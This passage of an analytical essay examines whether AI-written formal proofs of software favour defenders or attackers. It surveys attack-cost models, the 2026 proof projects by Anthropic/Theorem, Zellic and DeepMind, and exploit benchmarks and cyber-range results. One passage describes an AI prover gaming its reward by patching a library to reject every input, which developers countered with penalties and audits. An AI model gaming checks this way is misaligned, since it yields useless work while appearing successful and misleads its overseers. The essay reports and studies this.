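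Whether this is worth the money depends on how much potential attackers would gain from an attack. Suppose four attackers would gain $20,000, $30,000, $50,000 and $80,000, and each break-in costs the company $200,000. If an attack costs the attacker $10,000, all four attack, and the company loses $800,000.

- If the company closes the $10,000 route, two attackers give up and it saves $400,000.
- If it closes the $40,000 route as well, a third gives up and it saves another $200,000.
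- If it closes only the $40,000 route, or only the $60,000 route, it saves nothing.

Under this rule, verification pays when it closes the cheapest remaining route, the next-cheapest route costs more than some attackers stand to gain, and the proof costs less than the losses it prevents. A full proof may not be necessary, since any measure that raised the cost of the first route from $10,000 to $40,000 would deter the same two attackers. If ordinary hardening could do that for $50,000, the company would have no reason to pay more for a proof unless it also meant to close the other routes.

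AI can also change the prices. If it cut the cost of every open route by three quarters, the $40,000 route would cost $10,000 and all four attackers would return, even though the verified route was still closed.

Real attackers don't know how much effort every route takes, and many specialize. A gang that only knows how to exploit servers might give up when the server is secure, even if a phishing email would have worked. Displacement is therefore probably less complete in practice than the rule implies. Measuring how much displacement occurs, and how slowly organizations adopt safer software, requires records of real intrusions.

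### Layers and paths

Routes usually have several obstacles along them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from an industry group, models an attack as a choice among paths, each with several layers of defense. If *b* is the probability that an attacker gets past a layer, then

P(breach) = 1 − ∏ over paths (1 − ∏ over layers *b*)

where ∏ means "multiply together." The attacker has to beat every layer on a path, which helps the defender. Three layers that each fail 10 percent of the time let through one attack in a thousand. But the attacker needs only one path. With 100 such paths, the chance that at least one works is nearly 10 percent.

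Under the formula, the effect of a verified layer depends heavily on where it goes. A perfect layer on 80 of the 100 paths lowers the chance of a breach to 2 percent. A perfect layer at a point that all 100 paths pass through lowers it to zero, however weak the other layers are. This is a good argument for proving small components that everything else depends on, such as the kernel that keeps programs apart, but it holds only if every path passes through the component.

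Cloud Security Alliance also gives the example of an attacker who wants a company's production data. The attacker can exploit the database directly, with a chance of one in a billion, or phish a developer and use the passwords stored in the developer's browser, with a chance of about one in 2,200. Even a perfect proof for the database software would leave the total risk practically unchanged.

The paper describes its model as "conceptual rather than predictive" and compares it to the Drake equation, the formula for estimating the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. The model's probabilities are illustrative and based on practitioners' experience. This weakens the paper's conclusion that the mathematics currently favors attackers. If each path has three layers and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of a breach is 1 percent with 10 paths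 and nearly 100 percent with 10,000, and nobody knows how many paths a typical company has. The formula also treats paths as independent, although one stolen password may open several.

Another part of the model covers new flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe leave out. If ν usable flaws appear each month and defenders remove a fraction α of the open ones, the number open settles at ν/α. With 10 new flaws a month and a fifth of the open ones fixed, it settles at 50. Faster patching raises α, and verified components lower ν. The Cloud Security Alliance expects ν to fall mainly in new software. Nobody will verify old systems such as a factory controller that runs a ten-year-old kernel or an application whose only developer left years ago.

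In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), Lohn asks whether layers of defense can withstand the huge number of attacks that AI makes possible. Lohn calculates the chance that at least one attack succeeds as 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)*ᴺ*, where *N* independent attacks each face *n* layers that fail with probability *p*. With five attacks and ten layers, that chance is only 0.1 percent even if each layer fails 43 percent of the time. Each extra layer like these lets the defender face 2.3 times as many attacks at the same risk, so nine more layers would offset a thousandfold increase in attacks.

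That reassuring result assumes that attackers don't learn. In the extreme case Lohn considers, every layer stops the first attempt, but the attacker then knows how to beat it, so ten layers fall after 20 attempts. The defender has to catch the attacker before that happens. A verified layer is different because an attacker can't learn to break the proved property, no matter how many attempts they make, though they can still learn to bypass it.

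### Published forecasts and the reasons behind them

Researchers who have assessed the whole field disagree about which side AI will help. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, by Wenbo Guo, Yujin Potter and others, predicts that attackers will gain in the short term because of asymmetries between the two sides and the economics of attack and defense. It found in 2025 that AI had influenced offense more than defense. Criminals were already using AI on a large scale for deception, such as phishing and deepfakes, while defenders had made little use of it to sort and fix vulnerabilities. According to the paper, the balance could eventually tip toward defenders if they coordinate and build systems to be secure from the start.

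In *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) finds that AI has historically helped defenders by letting them respond to new threats at scale, but warns that more autonomous systems could reverse this.

Lohn thinks the question is too broad to have one answer. Lohn's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) considers what would happen if AI made everything in cybersecurity much cheaper. Defenders spend more than attackers today, so they would save more, but attackers could use their savings to attack more often. The additional attacks might steal more data but do less lasting damage to critical systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves the overall balance open. This is sensible given the models above, because the same improvement in AI can help either side, depending on how much each already invests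 and how much their discoveries overlap.

Lohn's longer study collects nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one. A proof would remove some of the offensive arguments, though only for the property it covers:

- **Attackers need only one success.** A million attempts to violate a proved property fail just as one does.
- **AI may find new flaws faster than defenders can fix them.** Lohn considers this the scenario most favorable to offense, and says it becomes "much less worrisome" if large parts of the digital world are provably secure. This is why Lohn recommends public funding for formal methods.
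- **Many programs share the same flaw.** One verified library could remove a class of flaws from every program that uses it. A mistake in the library's specification would be just as widely shared.

Proof would only partly meet defenders' need for reliability. Attackers can tolerate failed attempts, but a defender's faulty update can do as much damage as an attack, as when a CrowdStrike update grounded airlines in 2024. Code that engineers have proved correct before release needs fewer emergency patches. To benefit, however, an organization first has to replace its old code, which requires the same testing, downtime and approvals that already delay its patches.

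Attackers would keep other advantages. They choose whom to attack and when, so they can pick an organization that has no verified software or wait until the defender is vulnerable. They can also choose goals that a proof doesn't cover. A proof that a server never leaks memory doesn't stop someone with a stolen password from deleting its files. Proofs about code don't help people resist the large-scale deception that Guo, Potter and their colleagues describe.

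Lohn also expects AI to increase the amount and complexity of the code that defenders have to protect. If people write new software faster than AI can verify it, the unverified share of software will grow even as the number of proofs rises.

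## Experiments in which AI proves software safe

Whether a proof is worth producing depends on how much work it takes, and for years the best-known example was the seL4 kernel. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the work at about two person-years to build the kernel and twenty to verify it. Few defenders would put ten times as much work into proving a program as into writing it. In October and November 2026, three groups used AI to prove properties of compiled programs, and their results give a first idea of how the work required has changed.

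### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The largest project came from a security team at Anthropic and from Theorem, a formal-methods company. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

Anthropic and Theorem avoided writing specifications by reusing existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source software. To take part, a library's developers write a *fuzz harness*, a short function that receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library, for example to be read as a document. The two companies tried to prove that no input under 64 MB could make the harness crash.

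The method that Lim and colleagues describe would take the following steps on the earlier example, a program that copies messages into a 16-byte slot.

1. The developers already have a harness that passes its input to the message program.
2. A compiler combines the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple set of instructions. The build includes *sanitizers*, extra checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. Writing 256 bytes into the 16-byte slot now causes a crash instead of silently damaging the memory next to it.
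3. A tool joins this program to Theorem's mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process. It then generates the theorem to prove, which is that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
4. Claude tries to prove the theorem in Rocq. When it reaches the copying step, it has to show that the message fits in the slot. It can't, because a `len` of 252 passes the faulty check and the message doesn't fit.
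5. Claude patches the library, in this case by changing the check to `len <= 12`. The tool generates a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude proves that.
6. Rocq's checker tests the finished proof.

An AI rewarded for finishing proofs could cheat with its patches, for instance by making the library reject every input. That would stop the crashes but make the library useless. The developers therefore penalized patches, gave extra reward for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited the patches afterward.

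Besides memory errors, the theorem rules out infinite loops and failures of any checks that developers wrote into their own code, because it requires the program to end normally. Some harnesses compress their input, decompress it, and check that the result matches the original. For these, a proof that the harness never fails also proves that the library recovers the data it compressed. The theorem has to hold wherever the program sits in memory and however the modeled operating system responds. The 64 MB limit is a setting that the team could raise by regenerating the theorem and repeating the proof.

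Claude completed such proofs for 239 harnesses. The Anthropic report has 15 authors, so the project still took a lot of expert work, but much of it went into models and tools that later proofs can reuse.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. To check the interpreter against ordinary Python, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both. The results agreed for 99.95 percent of the programs, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

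### The size and price of the proofs

Published figures for the total size of the 239 proofs range from 180 million lines to a billion. OpenNET and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, both give 180 million. OpenNET also gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, and Lim and colleagues give the same number as the typical proof length. These figures are consistent with a total of 180 million, which works out to about 750,000 lines per proof, since a few very long proofs could easily pull the average above the typical length.

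Keles writes that Claude produced "a billion lines of Rocq" for the project. That would be 4.2 million lines per harness, seven times the typical figure. Keles may have included abandoned drafts or exaggerated. The better figure is 180 million lines.

The length of a proof matters less than its price, since nobody has to read it. Writing 600,000 lines once, at ten tokens a line, would take 6 million tokens, and failed attempts and the model's own reading would add many more. Suppose each proof took 100 million tokens in total. The AI Security Institute paid about $12,500 per 100 million tokens for its attack tests in April 2026. At that rate, all 239 proofs would cost about $3 million. This is only an illustration, but at anything near that price, a company that depends on one of these libraries could pay for its proof without much difficulty. Lim and colleagues still list token cost among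 the things that have to come down before verification can become routine, and they recommend reusing proofs when several libraries depend on the same code.

### A correct proof about a library with a bug

Developers write a fuzz harness to exercise a library quickly, so it typically calls the library's functions in one fixed order. Lim and colleagues show what testing in a fixed order can miss.

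The example is a small library that delivers data in chunks and remembers how far it has read. It should never read past the end of the data, but a bug allows this. The code limits each read to the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. If the data is 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read starts at byte 40 and continues 16 bytes past the end. Those 16 bytes could contain anything in memory, including someone else's secrets.

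The harness for this library reads the data once and then closes it. On a first read, the total length equals the remaining length, so the bug isn't triggered, and an AI can correctly prove that the harness never crashes on any input. But any ordinary program that reads twice can still trigger the bug.

Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries whose proofs are public to see how much the real harnesses leave out. On average, the harness called only 22.1 percent of the functions that a library offers to other programs. The share was 58 percent for zlib, 6.5 percent for cJSON, which reads a common data format, and 0.7 percent for Varnish, which speeds up websites. These figures somewhat understate what the proofs cover, because a function missing from the harness may still run when another function calls it. They can also overstate it, because a function counts as covered even if the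 harness calls it in only one way.

Lim and colleagues had AI agents write broader harnesses and then reviewed them. These harnesses treat the input as a list of instructions, such as "open, read 40 bytes, read 40 bytes, close," and skip any call that the library's rules forbid. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that uses the library properly. The new harnesses call 89.3 percent of the functions on average.

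Proving them safe is harder, and the group has released them as a challenge to others. In the proofs by Anthropic and Theorem, the AI could follow one short series of calls from a fresh start. With a broader harness, the series can be any length, and each call depends on what earlier calls did. The AI would have to find an invariant for the library, such as "the position never passes the end of the data," and show that every function preserves it. In real libraries, the invariants involve complicated structures in memory.

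The broader harnesses also work as fuzz tests, and Lim and colleagues found new bugs in the libraries by running them. A buyer who saw only the word "verified" might not expect ordinary testing to find more bugs.

### The programs people actually run

Anthropic and Theorem proved facts about programs that differ from the ones most people use. The proofs concern code for RISC-V processors, but Leip quotes the team's acknowledgment that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM. Most users also link the libraries dynamically, meaning that the operating system loads them when the program starts. The team linked them statically, which puts the library and the program into one file whose instructions never change. The models cover only one thread, so they don't cover bugs that appear when several parts of a program run at once. OpenNET adds that the proofs don't account for unusual behavior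 by real hardware.

Developers normally use sanitizers for testing and leave them out of finished products because they slow programs down. A proof that the test build never crashes is good evidence that the source code has no memory errors, since an error would have set off a sanitizer. But applying that evidence to the ordinary x86 build means trusting the compiler again and assuming that the library doesn't contain special code for x86, though many fast libraries do.

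On October 30, 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 released a machine-checked proof that covers a complete run, on an x86 processor, of a Linux program built with the standard library glibc. Leip believes it is the first such proof to be published. Zellic and V12 started in mid-September and took about six weeks, which included writing a model in Lean of how x86 programs run. They used AI models with guidance from human experts.

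Most of the difficulty came from code that runs before the program itself starts. At this stage, glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many different instructions as musl, the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used on RISC-V. For example, glibc calls `strcmp`, a function that compares pieces of text. The RISC-V version has 14 instructions, but on the processor in Zellic's test machine, glibc used a hand-optimized version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and the proof had to account for it.

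The theorem is that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. A run may instead crash or get stuck during startup, but the theorem still limits what the program can do before then, such as what it can print. The proof assumes a particular processor model, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the program. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem are stronger on memory requests because they cover every response in their model of Linux.

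Zellic and V12 describe their release as a research preview. It shows that this sort of proof is possible on the processors that run most servers, but not yet that anyone can produce such proofs in bulk. Their program is also single-threaded and statically linked, so the work does not yet cover ordinary dynamically linked programs.

### Signal's messaging code

A tool can generate a no-crash theorem because it looks the same for every program, but for a secrecy theorem someone has to define who may learn what. Google DeepMind took on a secrecy problem with AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that it announced on November 10, 2026. It applied the system to the core of the protocol that Signal uses to encrypt messages.

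Human experts decided what to prove, and the agents, which run on a Gemini model, wrote the proofs in Lean. *AlphaProof Code: KI beweist Signal-Verschlüsselung* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Google DeepMind says such tasks used to take expert teams years. Signal's staff gave feedback on the method.

Published figures for the size of the proof differ here too. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives "over three million lines", while the technical paper and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) give about 6.5 million. The technical paper is more detailed, so 6.5 million is probably the size of the whole proof, and the smaller figure may cover only part of it.

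As in the Anthropic project, the proof concerns a harness, which EconoTimes describes as a small compiled program that uses Signal's library to set up sessions between two people and exchange messages. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the library, including group chats. A proof like this also has to assume that the underlying cryptography is secure, since nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind modern encryption are hard to solve. Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, rightly separates what the team proved from the claim that Signal has "zero bugs."

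The team also tested its specification by putting two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered copy was insecure. If it had proved the altered code secure, the specification would have been missing something important. Two bugs are a small sample, and the team knew about both in advance, so the test gives limited assurance about flaws that nobody has thought of. It also shows that a prover can certify code as insecure as well as secure, which an attacker might find useful.

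### Why prove things about compiled code?

All three groups worked with machine instructions, even though people find source code much easier to reason about. They did so mainly because a proof about the instructions doesn't depend on a correct compiler, and compilers have bugs, as Donaldson's group found.

Verifying machine instructions also reduces the number of models people have to build and trust. Keles points out that verifying source code requires a separate model for each programming language, whereas programs in C, C++ and Rust all become the same kind of machine instructions. The rules of a processor are probably simpler than those of C++. A model of the processor also covers code that programmers wrote directly as machine instructions, like the fast version of `strcmp`. Nobody has to rewrite an old library in a language designed for verification, which matters because attackers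 mostly face old libraries.

Proofs about machine code are much longer than proofs about source code. A compiler discards most of the structure that helps people understand a program, such as variable names and the boundaries between data types, so the prover has to work out again what each piece of memory is for. The typical proof by Anthropic and Theorem has about 33 lines for every machine instruction. The seL4 team wrote about 23 lines of proof for every line of C, and one line of C usually becomes several instructions. Writing proofs this long would hardly be practical for a human team. Lim and colleagues suspect that harder theorems will still require the AI to recover some of the source code's structure.

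A proof about instructions is also valid for only one build, because recompiling the same source code with a newer compiler changes the instructions. Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, is working with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation on Signal Shot, a project to verify the Signal protocol and its source code, which is written in the language Rust (Lean FRO, 2026). A proof about source code could survive a change of compiler, but users would have to trust the compiler and the tool that translates Rust into Lean.

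### How much cheaper is a proof now?

At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, the 180 million lines for the open-source libraries would have taken 18,000 person-years. That figure overstates the labor saved, because people would have looked for shorter proofs and would never have attempted most of the ones Claude wrote.

The theorems also differ in strength. The seL4 team proved that its kernel meets a full specification of its behavior. A proof that a harness never crashes is much weaker, since a library can give wrong answers without crashing. The proof about the Linux kernel's zlib is closer to the seL4 proof, and the Signal proof also covers more than crashes. Both proofs, however, cover only a chosen piece of a larger system.

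Smaller projects allow a fairer comparison, because the people who did the work with AI have estimated how long the same work would have taken without it:

- Lean FRO reports that verifying the borrow checker of the programming language Move, which enforces rules about how programs share data, took 27 working days. The estimate without AI was five to six months, so the AI made the work about four or five times faster.
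- In Theorem's *lf-lean*, an earlier project, AI produced 1,276 translations into Lean, each with an automatically generated definition of what made it correct. Theorem estimates that people would have needed three person-months for the translation and two and a half person-years for the verification.
- A developer of software for the Monad blockchain spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* suggests that AI agents could now do more than 95 percent of that proof.

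Nobody can check the estimates of how long this work would have taken without AI, and they come from people who build or promote the tools. Even so, every estimate implies that AI made the work at least several times faster, and the larger projects would have been infeasible for teams of their size a few years ago. Proofs of limited properties, such as the absence of crashes in a program of some 20,000 instructions, are now practical for software that many people depend on. The evidence for richer properties is weaker because it comes from a few selected targets where experts wrote the specification.

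These experiments show that AI has lowered part of *D*, the investment a defender needs, in the ratio *A/D*. They don't measure *A*, the investment an attacker needs, because none of the three groups hired attackers to break both the verified programs and a comparable set of unverified ones. A verified library might be much harder to exploit, but if harnesses typically call a fifth of a library's functions, verification might make little difference to an attacker.

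### The bugs that proof attempts uncover

While trying to prove the 123 libraries safe, Claude found hundreds of bugs. One of them, listed in the public catalog of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-56132, was in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files. Certain inputs could make the library write past the end of a block of memory. Lim and colleagues note that some of the other bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try. Bentley's binary search also had a bug that appeared only with large inputs. A proof attempt finds such bugs because it must cover large inputs as well as small ones.

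Other groups have also found bugs while using AI for formal verification. Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that leading AI models often missed bugs when asked to review code but found them when asked to prove the code correct. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked a model to formalize another of the company's software packages, and that a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes.

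The most detailed account is Andrews and Zhang's *Formalizing CPython* (2026). They had Claude Opus 5.5 agents rewrite functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, in Lean. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent had to approve the work. By November 9, 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16 percent of CPython, and the agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean.

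The project also produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are minor, but ordinary Python code can trigger about 55 of them, crashing the interpreter or corrupting its memory. An attacker who can already run any Python code on a machine may gain little from these bugs, but they are more useful against services that run strangers' code and rely on the interpreter to contain it.

Andrews and Zhang explain why proofs uncover so much. Python has no precise written definition, and its manual barely covers odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while Python is looking up that object in it. To prove something about a function, the AI has to state exactly what happens in every such case, including those a reviewer can skip because they look unimportant. The checker rejects vague answers.

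This also makes a proof attempt a good way to look for vulnerabilities to exploit. The libraries' source code and fuzz harnesses are public, so an attacker with a capable model could try to prove the libraries safe and study the places where the proof fails. Anthropic (2026) privately tells a project's maintainers about the vulnerabilities Claude discovers and gives them time to prepare a fix before it publishes the details, whereas an attacker would keep the vulnerabilities secret.

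Until a proof is complete, attempting it has the same effect as any other improvement in bug search, which in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model can help the attacker at first. The attacker can also stop at the first usable bug. The defender has to fix every bug that blocks the proof, finish the proof, and get users to install the version it covers.

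## Experiments in which AI finds and builds exploits

The experiments with AI provers measured part of what a defender has to invest. Other experiments measure the attacker's side by testing whether an AI can break into the software or network it is given. In nearly all of these attack experiments, a program checks whether the attack worked.

The simplest test is whether the program crashes. When Anthropic used Claude to search for unknown flaws, it focused on memory corruption because a crash or a sanitizer's alarm confirms such a flaw, whereas a program with a logic error keeps running. A crash doesn't show that an attacker could do anything useful with the flaw, so other tests check whether an attack succeeds. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, the organizers hide a secret string, the flag, where only a successful attacker can read it. For *smart contracts*, which are programs on a blockchain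 that hold and pay out money, the test can be whether simulated money reaches the attacker's account.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, draws on about fifteen benchmarks. Four of them show how the tests differ:

| Benchmark | Material | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 old flaws, each with a description | A crash that doesn't occur in the patched version |
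| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the Linux kernel and other programs | Reading a secret string by running the attacker's own code |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Up to 16 points, with partial credit for steps toward running the attacker's code |
| SCONE-Bench | 405 smart contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025 | Taking simulated money |

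### Crashes and proofs as training signals

An oracle lets an AI search by trial and error. The AI can try an input, see whether the program crashes, and try another, even if it doesn't understand why the last one failed. Developers can also use the oracle for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer rewards correct answers. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the most important recent training techniques and gives mathematical proofs as one use. Working exploits suit the technique for the same reason proofs do, because a computer can check whether the model has succeeded. Models may also get better at exploits through training on ordinary programming. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding and exploiting flaws resembles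 software development.

A crash test usually takes much less time and computing than a proof check. A computer could run the message program on all 256 values of `len` in a moment, while a proof checker has to check every step of a proof, and the typical proof about an open-source library had about 600,000 lines. But a run that doesn't crash gives the AI little idea of what to try next. A proof checker reports which step failed and what remains to be proved, and some systems check each step as the model writes it, as Bengio and colleagues note. Attack tests can also be slow. Breaking into a network can take an AI many hours, and it may get no feedback on whether its approach was right until the end.

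Both signals can give false positives. A crash is always real, but it may come from a different flaw than the one being tested. According to Epoch AI, leading models can crash more than 95 percent of CyberGym's programs if any crash counts. Comparing the patched and unpatched versions removes some of these false positives, though Epoch AI suspects that it misses others. In ExploitGym, a machine can confirm that the model read the secret string, but another language model has to judge whether the first one used the intended flaw. A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, but it can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Developers who train a model on either signal therefore have to watch for ways it can pass the test without doing the intended work.

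Exploit tests and proof checkers differ most as training signals when the right answer is "this program is safe." A failed attack isn't enough to reward a model for that answer, because a better attacker might have succeeded. A developer can instead reward the model when a proof checker accepts its proof that the program is safe. Attackers have no use for this answer except to save effort, so here proof checkers give defenders a training signal that exploit tests can't replace.

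### DARPA's contests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, required checkable exploits long before language models could write them. In the 2016 final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, seven computer systems attacked and defended software without human help. To score with an attack, a system had to submit a "proof of vulnerability," which the organizers ran against the target. The proof had to either take control of particular values in the processor or read data from a secret region of memory.

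DARPA used the term "proof of vulnerability" again in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, to mean an input that set off a sanitizer. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source projects totaling 54 million lines of code. A successful patch had to fix the flaw without breaking the program's normal functions. DARPA reported that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent), at an average cost of about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted.

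These are combined totals, so they show what a defender could do with all seven systems. The contest also left out the slowest part of real patching, since no maintainer had to review the fixes and no user had to install them. Even so, the systems found 11 planted flaws that they couldn't fix, and an attacker with the same tools would have needed only to find them.

### Firefox, Chrome and the benchmarks of 2026

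Anthropic first tested Claude Opus 4.6 on old versions of the Firefox browser's code, where the model rediscovered a high share of the flaws that people had already reported. Some of those reports might have been in its training data, so Anthropic then had it look for unreported flaws in the current version. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs as a result. Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that this model had identified.

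The total also depends on how hard people searched, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview was twelve times better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found the same problem in figures from 21 organizations, whose reports of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April 2026 and 262 percent in May. Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organizations securing their software, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

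Several AI scanners had already checked the code of curl, a data-transfer tool, when Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it and reported four false positives. This fits antirez's argument that repeated searches of the same code run out of new results, and it suggests that a determined defender can remove most of what current models would find. But curl is only one project, and it is unusually well audited.

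Epoch AI is more confident that Mythos Preview was an advance in writing exploits. On Epoch's combined index, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Skill at writing exploits also helped with finding flaws, because a model that can exploit a suspected flaw can confirm that it is real before reporting it.

Models have since improved further. In Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), an unreleased model produced five complete attacks on major products:

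- two attacks, one on Chrome and one on Safari, that needed a single click from the user
- a way past the Android lock screen
- a remote attack that put Windows out of service
- a way to run code on Linux remotely with no action by the user

The companies that make these products employ some of the best security teams in the world. Attackers usually have to combine several flaws to get through these products' layers of defense, and the model did so.

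Benchmarks built from old flaws can quickly become too easy for new models. In February, Zhuo and colleagues listed 28.9 percent as the best score on CyberGym, and by June Epoch AI considered the benchmark essentially exhausted. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 100 percent on ExploitBench but 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have seen discussions of the older flaws in training, or the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. The 39.0 percent score is the better guide to how the model would do against newly discovered flaws.

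The same model scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow an attacker to run code, so the model may have exploited about two thirds of those. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in a separate set based on real systems, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

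### A hardened network for $168

An attack on a company usually involves many machines, not just a single product like a browser. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out such attacks using *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks. In its April 2026 test, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a much harder range.

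Zero Energy, a range that took five months to build, simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. The designers encrypted or signed internal traffic, installed automated protection on the machines, and gave administrators a dedicated workstation. Earlier ranges had a weak path that the designers had planted for the models to find, but this one had none. The models were given only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems. Recovering the scrambled form of one administrator's password counted as success, so a computer could again check the result.

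*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, ran experiments, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier cyber ranges.

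AISI says the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives a model that rating if, without human help, it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several reasons why the range was easier to attack than a well-defended real network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onward, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The range may have been harder to attack than a real network in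 other ways, since it had no old, neglected systems and no real users to trick.

The most important difference is probably that the range had no security staff and no AI to respond to alarms, so the models could fail any number of times without being stopped. If defenders had a 10 percent chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour, the chance of staying hidden for 15.4 hours would be 0.9^15.4, or about 20 percent, and for the fastest run it would be 57 percent. These odds are invented, but they show how a 100 percent success rate with no defenders could be much lower against a team that responds.

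AISI's April tests cost about $125 per million tokens, and the December tests cost about $2.30. Part of this drop is not specific to attacks. At the December rate, the estimate of $3 million for the 239 library proofs would fall to about $55,000. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different companies' models, and providers often charge less for text that a model has already processed. Cheaper tokens help provers as well as attackers, so lower prices alone don't shift the balance.

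### Bugs that set off no alarm

The argument that attackers benefit as much as defenders from checkable outputs is strongest for flaws that an oracle can detect and weaker for logic bugs. In December 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well AI finds logic bugs.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could find 21 logic bugs, reported between 2016 and 2026, in the unpatched code of a database, an image library and two compression tools. In the "blind" trials, the model had to work out which rule the code should obey, while in the "informed" trials, the researchers told it the rule. The model had three runs for each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. It had found the bug if one of its inputs produced different results in the patched and unpatched versions.

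The study compared four methods. In code review, the model read the code and tested suspected flaws. In an informal proof, it tried to argue in ordinary language that the code was correct. In the third method, it helped a fuzzer generate inputs. In the fourth, it directed a *symbolic execution* engine, which treats inputs as unknowns and works out which values would make the program take a given path.

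| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 confirmed by the engine |

Fuzzing did badly because it needs an oracle, a check that detects when a program has misbehaved, and these bugs didn't trigger one. The methods that worked relied on understanding what the code was meant to do.

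The researchers needed the patches to tell whether the model had succeeded. An attacker looking for an unknown bug has no patched version to compare with. The model also could not use the comparison to search by trial and error, because scoring happened only after each run ended. A good part of offense therefore lacks the quick, automatic signal that makes memory errors so well suited to AI.

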